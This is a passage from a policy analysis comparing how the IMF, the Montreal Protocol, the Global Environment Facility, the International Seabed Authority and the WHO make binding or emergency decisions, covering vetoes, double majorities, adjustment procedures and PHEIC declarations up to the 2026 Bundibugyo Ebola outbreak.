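Creating SDRs was slower. A general allocation gives every member new reserves in proportion to its quota, which it can exchange for hard currency. In April 2020 the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, opposed one because almost 70 percent would go to G20 countries, most of which did not need it. His objection had merit, since allocating by quota is an inefficient way to help poor countries. But the American veto meant that even a majority that found the case for an allocation stronger could not approve one. In February 2021 his successor, Janet Yellen, announced support,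 and members received the SDRs six months later. The amount was small enough that US law did not require a vote in Congress.

The 2009 allocation, under the same 85 percent rule, took only 148 days because the United States supported it. The threshold itself therefore seems to add about five months of procedure. The rest of the wait in 2020 and 2021 came from the US position, which changed only after an election.

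### How the 2010 reform took five years

The 2010 reform was delayed even after governments had agreed to it. According to the IMF's *G20 Agreement on Quotas and Governance*, G20 ministers wanted to double quotas and shift votes towards fast-growing developing economies. The governors approved the plan that December, but it was then held up in members' legislatures before it could enter into force.

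The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* describes two changes that the members had tied together. An amendment on how members choose the Executive Board needed acceptance by three fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. The quota increase needed consent from members with 70 percent of quotas, which they had given by 2013, but it could take effect only after the amendment did. Because of this link, the US Congress could hold up both.

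The IMF staff paper *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) still proposed another six-month delay on 17 December 2015. Congress approved the reform the next day, and it entered into force 39 days later.

The Fund kept lending throughout because it could borrow from its richer members to supplement its own resources. A body that could not borrow in this way would have had to wait for Congress.

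### What determines the Fund's response speed

Ashoka Mody and Diego Saravia, in *The Response Speed of the International Monetary Fund* (2013), studied the time between the start of a financial crisis and the start of an IMF programme. More severe crises were more likely to lead to a programme, and led to one sooner. Political ties to the United States also made a programme more likely, but sped up the response mainly in major crises.

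Mody and Saravia found no robust evidence that the Fund had become faster overall, but from the mid-1990s its speed depended more on how severe the crisis was. This change may be partly due to a fast-track procedure for approving loans, which the Fund created in 1995 after Mexico's currency collapse. South Korea asked for help on 21 November 1997, and the Board approved a loan of more than 19 times the country's quota on 4 December.

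The voting rule for loans was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why help came sooner in some crises than in others. Much of the delay occurs outside the Board. A majority of directors can approve a loan in an afternoon, but only after a government has asked for it and accepted conditions that its voters may hate. Mody and Saravia found that democracies had tended to put off programmes, at least in earlier crises.

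The American connection is harder to interpret because the statistics cannot show whether it reflects the weight of American votes, informal pressure on the staff, or simply American ties to countries whose collapse would hurt many others.

### The emergency clause

Article XXVII of the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) lets the Executive Board suspend certain provisions for up to one year when an emergency or unforeseen circumstances threaten the Fund's activities. Suspension requires 85 percent of the total voting power. The provisions mostly concern the Fund's own finances, such as the conditions for borrowing, the repayment schedule and some charges. The Fund may write substitute rules to apply during the suspension.

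After a year, only the Board of Governors can extend the suspension, and only if it finds that the emergency continues. The extension again requires an 85 percent majority and can last at most two more years. The Executive Board can end the suspension at any time by a simple majority of all votes, so ending it is easier than starting it. The 1944 version was stricter, requiring a unanimous vote of the directors and limiting the suspension to 120 days.

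The Fund appears never to have used the clause, even in 2008 or 2020. One reason is that the ordinary rules are easier to use, since the emergency clause requires 85 percent of the votes. For example, the Articles normally bar a loan that would raise the Fund's holdings of a member's currency above 200 percent of that member's quota, but the Board can waive the limit for a particular country by a simple majority, as it did for South Korea.

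The clause might still be useful if a shock hit so many members at once that individual waivers became unworkable. Even then, the United States could block its use, so it would not protect against a delay like the one in the SDR allocation.

### Who stays and who builds alternatives

Any member can leave the Fund by written notice, which takes effect the day it arrives. Very few have done so, and none was a large contributor. Poland left in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965. The members expelled Czechoslovakia in 1954. Apart from Cuba, all of these countries or their successor states later rejoined.

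The United States has left the WHO and is leaving UNESCO, which both give each member one vote, but it remains in the Fund, where it has a veto. That fits the theory that powerful states stay in international bodies because they have control over them. It also fits the simpler view that the Fund is more useful to these states, since it supports their trading partners and banks.

China has the strongest complaint, because no other member's share of votes falls so far below its share of the world economy. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) calculates that China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, almost three times its current share of votes. The report also notes that the United States has fewer votes than its economy would justify, but has chosen this because a smaller share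 costs it less and still preserves its veto.

China has stayed in the Fund and built alternatives to it. Many observers see its frustration over voting shares as one motive for founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in January 2016, the month the Fund's 2010 reform took effect. China has 26.4 percent of the votes at the AIIB, and the most important decisions there need 75 percent, so it can block them alone. China therefore objects to its own share of the votes at the Fund, and hardly to weighted voting or vetoes.

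The AIIB finances development, so it competes more with the World Bank than with the Fund. The closest substitutes for the Fund are two pools of emergency credit, one among East Asian governments and one among the original BRICS countries. No member has drawn on either. Both also require an IMF programme before a country can borrow its full share, so for now they supplement the Fund more than they replace it.

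The members that have complained most have also kept paying. By October 2025, China, India, Brazil, Russia and South Africa had all consented to the Fund's latest quota increase, although it did not raise their shares. The United States had not consented by then.

### Quota reform in 2026

The governors approved that increase on 15 December 2023, with 92.86 percent of the votes in favour (IMF, 2023). It would raise every quota by 50 percent, to a total of SDR 715.7 billion, leaving the shares almost unchanged. For it to take effect, members with 85 percent of quotas must consent individually. Members with 36.65 percent had done so by October 2024, and members with 72.78 percent a year later. If every member except the United States consented, the total would reach only 82.57 percent.

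If the consent threshold had been 70 percent, as it was for the 2010 increase by itself, the members could have gone ahead in 2025. But a quota rises only if its holder consents. If the 132 members that had agreed by then had raised their quotas without the United States, the American share of votes would have fallen to about 12 percent, and the United States would have lost its veto. The 85 percent threshold therefore protects the veto it gives the United States.

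The Board has meanwhile postponed the deadline several times, which takes only a simple majority. It did so by a silence procedure in November 2025, and in May 2026 it postponed the deadline again, to 15 November 2026.

The American government favours the increase, and its budget request for 2027 again asked Congress to approve it (Debevoise and Bombassaro, *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*). Lawder, a Reuters journalist, notes that the increase would need no budgetary outlay, because it would mostly move American money from a separate crisis fund into the quota. Even so, finance ministers meeting in Bangkok on 16 and 17 October were still urging members to finish their approvals, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business news site.

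Quota shares are harder to agree on. In April 2026 the Fund's ministerial committee endorsed principles for the next review, summarised in the chair's statement (IMF, 2026). Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but the poorest members should be protected and no single review should change shares excessively. The principles set no figures or date. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect a decision in 2028 and warn that many will see it as illegitimate if shares do not change. They identify American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as a main obstacle.

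The BRICS countries agreed on a joint proposal for a new formula in July 2025. It combines GDP, purchasing power and the relative value of currencies, according to VOV World, Vietnam's state broadcaster. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reported that their finance chiefs repeated the demand for a stronger voice in September 2026. Smaller developing countries worry that they could lose votes to China and India. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported in October that the Fund was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24 group of developing countries wanted protection for small members.

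Voting shares must add up to 100 percent, so raising one member's share lowers the share of others. If China's share rose to 17.7 percent to match its economy and everyone else's shrank in proportion, the American share would fall to about 14.5 percent, below the 15 percent needed for a veto. China would gain a veto, but the United States could use its current one to block the change. A reform that preserved the American veto would have to take more from Europe and Japan or raise the majority threshold again.

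### Should votes follow money?

The best argument for weighting votes by contribution is that lenders will not give money to a body that borrowers control. If each of the 191 members had one vote, a majority of 96 could approve loans to themselves while providing less than a tenth of the Fund's resources. The large economies would then put their money elsewhere, and the Fund would have little to lend to the poor countries that had gained an equal vote.

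Critics reasonably reply that it is circular to justify current voting shares by current contributions. A quota limits both a member's payment and its votes, so China cannot gain votes by contributing more unless other members agree to raise its quota. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has readily given more money where doing so has little or no effect on its votes. A quota payment is also more like a deposit than a gift, because the member receives a claim on the Fund and earns interest on part of it.

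This reply is a stronger objection to the present weights than to weighted voting itself. A formula that automatically adjusted the weights as the world economy changed would address most of the problem, but the members who would lose voting share would first have to vote for it.

The argument for weighting votes by contribution is strongest for a lender, because the members with the most votes also stand to lose the most money from a bad decision. Proposals to weight votes by equity in an international AI project rest on the same reasoning. It applies less well to other emergencies. A country where an epidemic begins may contribute almost nothing to the common budget, so weighted votes would give it almost no say over whether to close its own borders.

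## Double majority: adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities of rich and poor countries to tighten its controls, whereas the IMF weights votes by money. Once the parties adopt a tighter limit, it binds them within months and, unlike the IMF's 2010 quota reform, needs no approval from national parliaments.

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty's meetings. The decision rule's contribution is harder to determine.

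### Adjustments and amendments

The Protocol lists the chemicals it controls and sets a timetable of limits on producing and consuming each one. Parties can change the limits on a listed chemical through an adjustment, which binds all parties without ratification. Adding chemicals or rewriting other parts of the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The London Amendment of 1990 added carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, to the list of controlled substances, with a phase-out by 2000. In 1992 the parties used an adjustment to bring that date forward to 1996. The new date bound every state that had accepted controls on the solvent, even if its parliament opposed the change. Neither date bound a state that had not ratified the London Amendment, because an adjustment can only tighten a duty that a state already has.

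A government that joins therefore agrees in advance to limits it may later oppose. It cannot exempt itself with a reservation, and leaving takes a year's notice, which is longer than any adjustment has taken to enter into force. But a government often has time to leave before a stricter limit applies, since the first one may take effect only some years after the adjustment enters into force.

What governments give up is narrow. They let the other parties change numbers and dates in a timetable for chemicals they have already agreed to control. (A cap on the computing power used to train AI models could take the same form.)

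### Why an adjustment takes at least a year

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure for adjustments. It starts with expert panels, which assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. The Secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

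At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote "as a last resort". A proposal then needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The UN Secretary-General notifies all parties of the result, and the adjustment enters into force six months after that notice unless the decision sets a different date.

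The two waiting periods add up to a year, but the whole process takes longer. The second period starts with the notice, as the United Nations stated when it announced the 1997 adjustments, and the notice can take months to prepare. All seven rounds of adjustments so far have entered into force seven to ten months after the parties adopted them. Including the six months before the meeting, the total is 13 to 16 months.

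A proposal that just misses the deadline for one annual meeting has to wait for the next, so it takes about two years to enter into force. An extraordinary meeting could avoid that wait, but the six months' notice would still apply. The parties can, however, shorten the wait after adoption by writing an earlier date into the decision.

Whether a year is fast depends on how quickly the danger grows. In 2016, consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the coolants that replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals, was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. At that rate, consumption doubles every five to seven years, so a year's delay does limited harm, but it would do far more if the danger doubled every few months.

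### How London changed the rule

Under the 1987 treaty, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties, and those parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Most of that consumption was in industrial countries at the time, so a few large ones could block a proposal together, as large contributors can at the IMF.

The original treaty also included a cut that parties could vote to block but did not have to vote to approve. They had to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, unless two thirds of the parties, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2018).

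In June 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test for adjustments with the two separate majorities. The text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990). The developing group consists of "Article 5 parties", which Article 5 defines as developing countries with low consumption per person. The article also gave them ten extra years to comply.

Suppose the treaty had 40 industrial parties and 20 developing ones. Under the 1987 rule, the industrial countries could pass an adjustment alone, because they had two thirds of the votes and most of the consumption. Under the London rule, they would also need the votes of at least 11 developing countries. This was a valuable assurance for states that had not yet joined, including China and India, where refrigerator use was expected to grow enormously.

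The old rule would also have worked badly later, because tying votes to a harmful activity gives more weight to the states that are slowest to give it up. Industrial countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. In between, almost all the remaining consumption was in developing countries, so a test based on consumption would have let them block any adjustment and left the industrial countries with hardly any weight.

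The London Amendment also narrowed the procedure. Under the 1987 text, a two-thirds vote was enough to add a chemical. The amendment deleted that provision, so governments could refuse controls on new chemicals by not ratifying them.

### Who can block an adjustment

The Protocol has 198 parties, of which 148 are developing countries under Article 5 and 50 are not. The European Union is a party, but it votes in place of its members, so at most 197 votes can be cast.

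| Requirement | Votes available | Votes needed | Votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all parties | 197 | 132 | 66 |
| Majority of developing countries | 148 | 75 | 74 |
| Majority of other parties | 49 | 25 | 25 |

If every party votes, the smallest blocking minority is 25 of the industrial and transition countries, about 13 percent of all parties. The 27 members of the European Union all belong to this group, so they can block any adjustment if they vote together. The United States, Russia and Japan together cannot.

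The separate majority for developing countries adds nothing when every party votes. A proposal then needs 132 votes and the richer group has only 49, so at least 83 developing countries must support it, which is more than the 75 needed for their own majority. Developing countries gained this protection because their number grew. The separate majority requirement now matters mainly for the richer group, which would otherwise be easy to outvote.

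The thresholds count only parties that are present and vote. If 30 of the richer countries voted at a meeting, 15 of them could block an adjustment. The grouping also reflects past circumstances more than present wealth, since China, Saudi Arabia and Singapore all count as developing countries under the treaty.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, most recently in 2018.

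| Adopted | Main changes | In force |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | CFCs: from a 50 percent cut to a phase-out by 2000. Halons, used in fire extinguishers: from a freeze to a phase-out by 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Phase-outs moved forward: CFCs and carbon tetrachloride from 2000 to 1996, methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996, halons from 2000 to 1994 | September 1993 |
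| Vienna, December 1995 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide: phase-out by 2010 in industrial countries and a freeze in developing ones. HCFCs, transitional coolants: a lower cap in industrial countries and a phase-out by 2040 in developing ones | August 1996 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2005 in industrial countries and by 2015 in developing ones | June 1998 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Falling limits on what industrial countries could still produce for developing ones, reaching zero for CFCs in 2010 | July 2000 |
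| Montreal, September 2007 | HCFCs: phase-out in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030, with lower interim limits in industrial countries | May 2008 |
| Quito, November 2018 | HCFCs: small additional uses allowed in industrial countries, such as servicing existing fire protection equipment | June 2019 |

The dates for industrial countries apply to the general phase-outs, which had exemptions for essential or critical uses. The early rounds were ambitious. Within about five years of signing a treaty to halve CFC consumption by the late 1990s, the parties had agreed to end consumption by 1996. They adopted five rounds of adjustments in the first decade and have adopted only two since, partly because fewer limits were left to tighten. The latest round loosened the rules slightly, so a fast procedure can also weaken a treaty.

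### A vote that nobody has used

The parties adopted all these adjustments by consensus. The best evidence is a statement the Executive Secretary, Megumi Seki, made in July 2026 during a dispute over a much less important matter, a seat on the committee that reviews compliance. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Seki told delegates that a vote on the seat would mark the first failure to find consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history.

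The dispute had begun the previous November, when the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate. Czechia nominated itself, and 24 governments spoke in support, while Russia objected. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) reports that the delegates were still arguing around midnight and put off the decision to an extraordinary meeting. That meeting, held eight months later, lasted about an hour. The group had by then agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties approved the choice by acclamation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

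So the parties have never used the double majority to adopt an adjustment without consensus. The threat of a vote may still have influenced the bargaining, but it becomes less convincing when nobody has carried it out in almost 40 years. The eight-month wait over a committee seat suggests that the parties would go to great lengths to avoid a vote, though they could wait that long because little depended on the seat.

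The need for consensus still stops proposals. In November 2026, the parties could not agree on arrangements for atmospheric monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, and postponed both.

### Ten years of the Kigali Amendment

Amending the treaty takes much longer than adjusting it. The parties had to amend it to control HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. They agreed on the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

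The amendment needed 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019, 808 days after its adoption, but only for the states that had ratified it. China and India ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the 198 parties had ratified by mid-November 2026, leaving 22 outside the amendment ten years after its adoption.

The 2007 adjustment on HCFCs is the closest comparison, because it too concerned coolants and imposed large costs on developing countries. Under the notice rule, the parties had to receive the proposals by mid-March 2007. The stricter timetable became binding 14 months later, in May 2008, on every party that had accepted the HCFC controls.

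This comparison exaggerates the advantage of adjustments. Much of the argument before Kigali was about whether an ozone treaty should deal with climate change. The HCFC talks could skip that kind of question because an earlier amendment had settled it. Universal ratification was also slow for previous amendments. *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2013) records 192 ratifications of the Beijing Amendment in October 2013, almost 14 years after its adoption.

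Binding limits can also take years to apply. After the 2007 adjustment, the first stricter limit for industrial countries applied in 2010, and developing countries had until 2013 to freeze their consumption. Under the Kigali Amendment, the cuts began in 2019 for most industrial countries, while some developing countries do not start until 2028. Missing ratifications matter less when the large producers have joined. World consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, even though more than 20 parties had yet to ratify.

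The treaty now controls HFCs, so the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. They cannot do the same for nitrous oxide, which the treaty does not control. A delegate told the July 2026 meeting that emissions of the gas now equal those of all controlled ozone-depleting substances combined. Lesotho proposed asking the expert panels for an assessment but withdrew the proposal to consult other African governments. Several states objected even to this request for information, which could have led to a new obligation, saying that their farming depends on activities that release the gas.

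### Why states stayed in

Every UN member state has joined the Protocol and none has withdrawn, even though members accept binding limits without ratification and those limits can become expensive. The voting rule may have reassured them, but several other features of the treaty could explain why they stayed.

Substitutes made the limits cheaper to meet. When governments signed the treaty in 1987, industry had no obvious replacement for CFCs and expected any it found to be costly. By 1990 the prospects were better. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records a speaker telling the London meeting that manufacturers were constantly developing substitute technologies.

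The voting rule is the same for every listed chemical, so differences between chemicals can help test this explanation. Where good substitutes were available, as for most uses of CFCs, the parties moved quickly to a complete phase-out. Aircraft designs now in production will rely on halon 1301 for at least another 50 years, and airlines depend on recycled stocks that experts expect to run out around 2035. The parties left methyl bromide for quarantine outside the phase-out, and that use continues even though safer alternatives exist. The CFC and halon cases support the importance of substitutes, but the methyl bromide case suggests that a substitute is not enough if governments have little incentive to adopt it.

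The expert panels reduced arguments about what was feasible. The technology panel has 19 members and draws on more than 150 volunteers who know how industries make and use these chemicals. A government that claimed it could not comply had to persuade people who knew the alternatives in detail, and the treaty allowed exemptions where the claim was justified. This fits Maggi and Morelli's condition that an outvoted state complies when it loses little by doing so.

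Developing countries cared most about money. The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs they incur in meeting the limits. The treaty explicitly states that their ability to comply "will depend upon" financial help and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help is inadequate may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not then start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the matter.

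The Fund's governing committee has seven members from each group, so donors cannot run it alone. The parties gave it a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, then agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. The technology panel's estimates of need had ranged from about $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. Donors replied that earlier estimates had been too high, leaving large sums unspent. If compliance worsens over the next three years while the voting rule stays the same, that will be evidence that compliance depended more on the Fund than on the voting rule.

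Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The London Amendment extended these bans to states that had joined the Protocol but refused the controls on a particular chemical. A country that needed coolants for its refrigerators could therefore lose its suppliers by declining to ratify. The Kigali Amendment's equivalent ban on trade in HFCs does not start until 2033, which may be one reason some governments have been slow to ratify it.

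The parties can also suspend trade with a member. They did this for the first time in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea because it had repeatedly exceeded its limits. North Korea remains a party to the protocol.

These causes cannot be cleanly separated, because the parties created the Fund, changed the voting rule and extended the trade measures in the same package in 1990. The voting rule is the least likely to have kept states in the Protocol, since the parties have never used it, but it is more likely to have helped persuade them to join. Developing countries were accepting a procedure that could tighten their obligations without ratification, so it was sensible for them to ask in return that decisions also require a majority of developing countries.

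Remaining a party to the Protocol also includes contributing to the Secretariat's budget. The Secretariat warned in 2026 that its cash could fall below the required reserve by 2031 if parties kept paying only three quarters of their contributions.

### Other ways to count two majorities

The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects mainly in developing countries, counts the same members both by number and by contribution. Its 32-member Council seeks consensus, but if it votes, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries and of countries that provided 60 percent of the contributions. Either a large enough group of recipients or a few large donors can therefore block a decision. In the Montreal Protocol's richer group, by contrast, votes are equal regardless of contribution, so Monaco's counts as much as that of the United States. A Council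 member who represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately, which an IMF director cannot do.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, has a 36-member Council divided into four chambers. The chambers represent the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, the major exporters, and developing countries. Most substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. The first three chambers have four seats each, so three states can block a decision that the other 33 support, whereas blocking under a two-thirds rule alone would take 13.

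If each state independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting a proposal, at least one of the three small chambers will block it about 1 percent of the time. If that chance falls to 70 percent, the risk of a block rises to 23 percent. The real risk is higher because the members of a chamber share economic interests and tend to object to the same things.

The Authority also uses a reversed vote. If its expert commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless the Council rejects it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Regulations for commercial mining, however, need consensus in the Council. In 2021, Nauru triggered a two-year deadline for completing them, which passed in July 2023 without an agreement.

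The United States has never joined the Authority. The refusal to give it weighted votes, a common explanation, was one part of the original dispute. President Ronald Reagan set out his objections to the draft Law of the Sea treaty in January 1982. He asked for a decision-making role that reflected members' economic interests and financial contributions. He also objected to forced transfers of technology, obstacles to mining, and amendments that could bind the United States without the Senate's consent.

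Reagan's government nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which included a procedure for tightening limits without further Senate approval. The procedure applied only to a short list of chemicals, and the voting rule at the time gave special weight to the countries that consumed the most of them.

A 1994 agreement on seabed mining met most of the American objections. It created the chambers, reserved a Council seat for the United States if it joined, and removed the compulsory transfers of technology. President Bill Clinton's government signed the agreement even though it did not include weighted votes, so their absence does not explain why the United States has still not joined. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority and has never held a final vote on this one. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to block it.

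## Emergency powers given to one official: the World Health Organization

Tightening a limit under the Montreal Protocol takes at least a year. By contrast, in May 2026 WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an Ebola epidemic in central Africa a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) two days after a laboratory identified the virus. He did so without a vote by governments and before his expert advisory committee had met. Despite the quick declaration, the epidemic had killed more than 6,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) by early December.

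The Director-General's delegated emergency power is a power to warn and advise, and governments remain free to ignore the advice.

### How the Director-General decides

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that nearly every state has joined. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A government has 24 hours after assessing an event to tell the WHO if it might qualify.

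Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, relying mainly on information from the state where it is happening. If he believes it is, he must consult that state. If the state agrees, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he also asks the committee whether there is an emergency, and then decides under Article 49. An unwilling government can therefore delay the decision by two days and a committee meeting, but cannot veto it.

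The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster, and they should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state, though the Regulations do not strictly require it. That state may present its views to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. The committee gives its advice, and the Director-General makes "the final determination".

The Regulations are less clear about whether the committee has to meet before the Director-General declares an emergency. For cases where the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, Article 12(2) mentions the committee only in connection with recommendations. But Article 12(4) lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in deciding whether there is an emergency. Until 2026 every Director-General had convened the committee before declaring one.

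### What the advice requires

Article 15 requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations once he has declared a PHEIC. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless he renews them, and they may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. The second limit has had little effect in practice. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still issuing recommendations on it in 2023.

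Article 43 lets states go further than the WHO recommends if the extra measures rest on scientific principles and available evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. It must also review the measure within three months. The WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot order it to lift the measure.

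### How long declarations have taken

The WHO has declared nine PHEICs since the Regulations took effect in 2007. The table leaves out polio in 2014 and Zika in 2016 because neither has an obvious starting date.

| Emergency | Starting point | Declared | Days | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009, United States reports cases | 25 April 2009 | 7 | Met the same day and supported it |
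| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014, WHO announces Guinea's outbreak | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Agreed at its first meeting |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 August 2018, DRC declares an outbreak | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Declined three times, then agreed |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, first report from Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided on 22–23 January, agreed a week later |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022, United Kingdom reports a case | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Declined in June, divided in July |
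| Mpox, new strain | 25 July 2024, Burundi declares an outbreak | 14 August 2024 | 20 | Agreed at its first meeting |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 15 May 2026, laboratory confirmation | 17 May 2026 | 2 | Met two days later and agreed |

The comparison depends on when counting starts. The new mpox strain had been spreading in the DRC since about September 2023, so counting from then would add more than ten months. In 2026 the WHO received its first alert ten days before the laboratory result.

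The same article gave the Director-General the decision in every case, yet the delay ranged from two days to almost a year. Much of the difference came from how the Director-General used the committee. In January 2020 Tedros could have declared an emergency while the committee was split, but he waited for it to meet again. Jee (2020), one of the committee's 15 members, describes the two meetings in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. In practice the committee had something close to a veto until July 2022, when Tedros declared mpox an emergency although nine members were against it and six in favour.

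The longest delay blamed on the WHO itself was in the West African Ebola outbreak. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* concludes that the outbreak met the legal criteria in March 2014, five months before the declaration, and that the delay led to unnecessary deaths. It attributes the hesitation partly to accusations in 2009 that the WHO had overreacted to H1N1. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that later inquiries were all critical, and some held that better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. That estimate covers the whole response, so the late declaration accounts for only part of it. A comparison of H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika suggests that slow mobilisation caused more delay than poor surveillance did.

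The affected country's economic importance may also matter. Maffioli (2020), in *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, argues that governments responded faster to COVID-19 than to Ebola in 2014 because of China's role in the world economy. With only two cases, we cannot tell whether the faster response was due to China's role or to the difference between the diseases, since a respiratory virus threatens distant countries much more than Ebola does.

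### Whether the committees applied the criteria consistently

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* examines 101 committee statements issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Like earlier research, it finds that committees applied the three legal criteria inconsistently.

The committee did not recommend declaring an emergency over MERS, a respiratory disease that emerged in the Middle East, partly because it saw no established spread between humans. In January 2020 it knew that COVID-19 was spreading between humans and still did not recommend one. With Zika, gaps in knowledge counted as a reason to declare an emergency, although they could as easily have been a reason to wait.

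The committee's decisions contradicted the criteria most clearly during the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak. At one of the meetings where it declined to recommend a PHEIC, the committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but did not think formal recommendations would improve the response. A month later, a case appeared in Goma, a city of two million, and the committee changed its mind. One reason members gave was that the world needed to take notice, which is not among the criteria.

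Committee statements became clearer after COVID-19, and their average length grew from about 1,020 words to almost 3,000. Mpox in 2022 was the first case in which a committee discussed all three criteria in substance. But statements contain only what committees choose to publish, so better explanations do not necessarily mean that the decisions became more consistent.

Having a single alarm probably leads to some inconsistency. A declaration can bring attention and money but also border closures, so a committee will want to consider whether it would help, which the legal definition of an emergency does not cover. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee complained that the choice was too "restrictive and binary".

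### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

In April 2026 a cluster of unexplained deaths appeared around Mongbwalu, a mining area in the DRC's Ituri province (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, 2026). On 5 May the WHO received an alert that included the deaths of four health workers within four days. The national laboratory in Kinshasa tested 13 blood samples on 14 May, and the next day eight were positive for Bundibugyo virus (*Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response*). This rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus has no approved vaccine or treatment. On 15 May the DRC declared an outbreak, and Uganda confirmed a case in its capital, Kampala, in a man who had travelled from the DRC.

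Tedros consulted both health ministers and declared a PHEIC early on Sunday 17 May. By then there were ten confirmed cases across the two countries, and 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he declared it because the high share of positive samples, and two cases in Kampala with no apparent link to each other, pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. In terms of the formula for acting on uncertain evidence, the probability of danger was already high and waiting would have done serious harm.

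In remarks published by the WHO (2026) on 20 May, Tedros cited Article 12 and said he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee. The legal basis was reasonable because both governments agreed, and in that case Article 12(2) leaves only the recommendations to the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that there was an emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the temporary recommendations that followed on 22 May.

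Some documents, such as the WHO African office's report *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), date the declaration to 16 May. The declaration itself gives 17 May, as do later accounts such as *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. Tedros acted early on a Sunday morning, so the difference may be a matter of hours.

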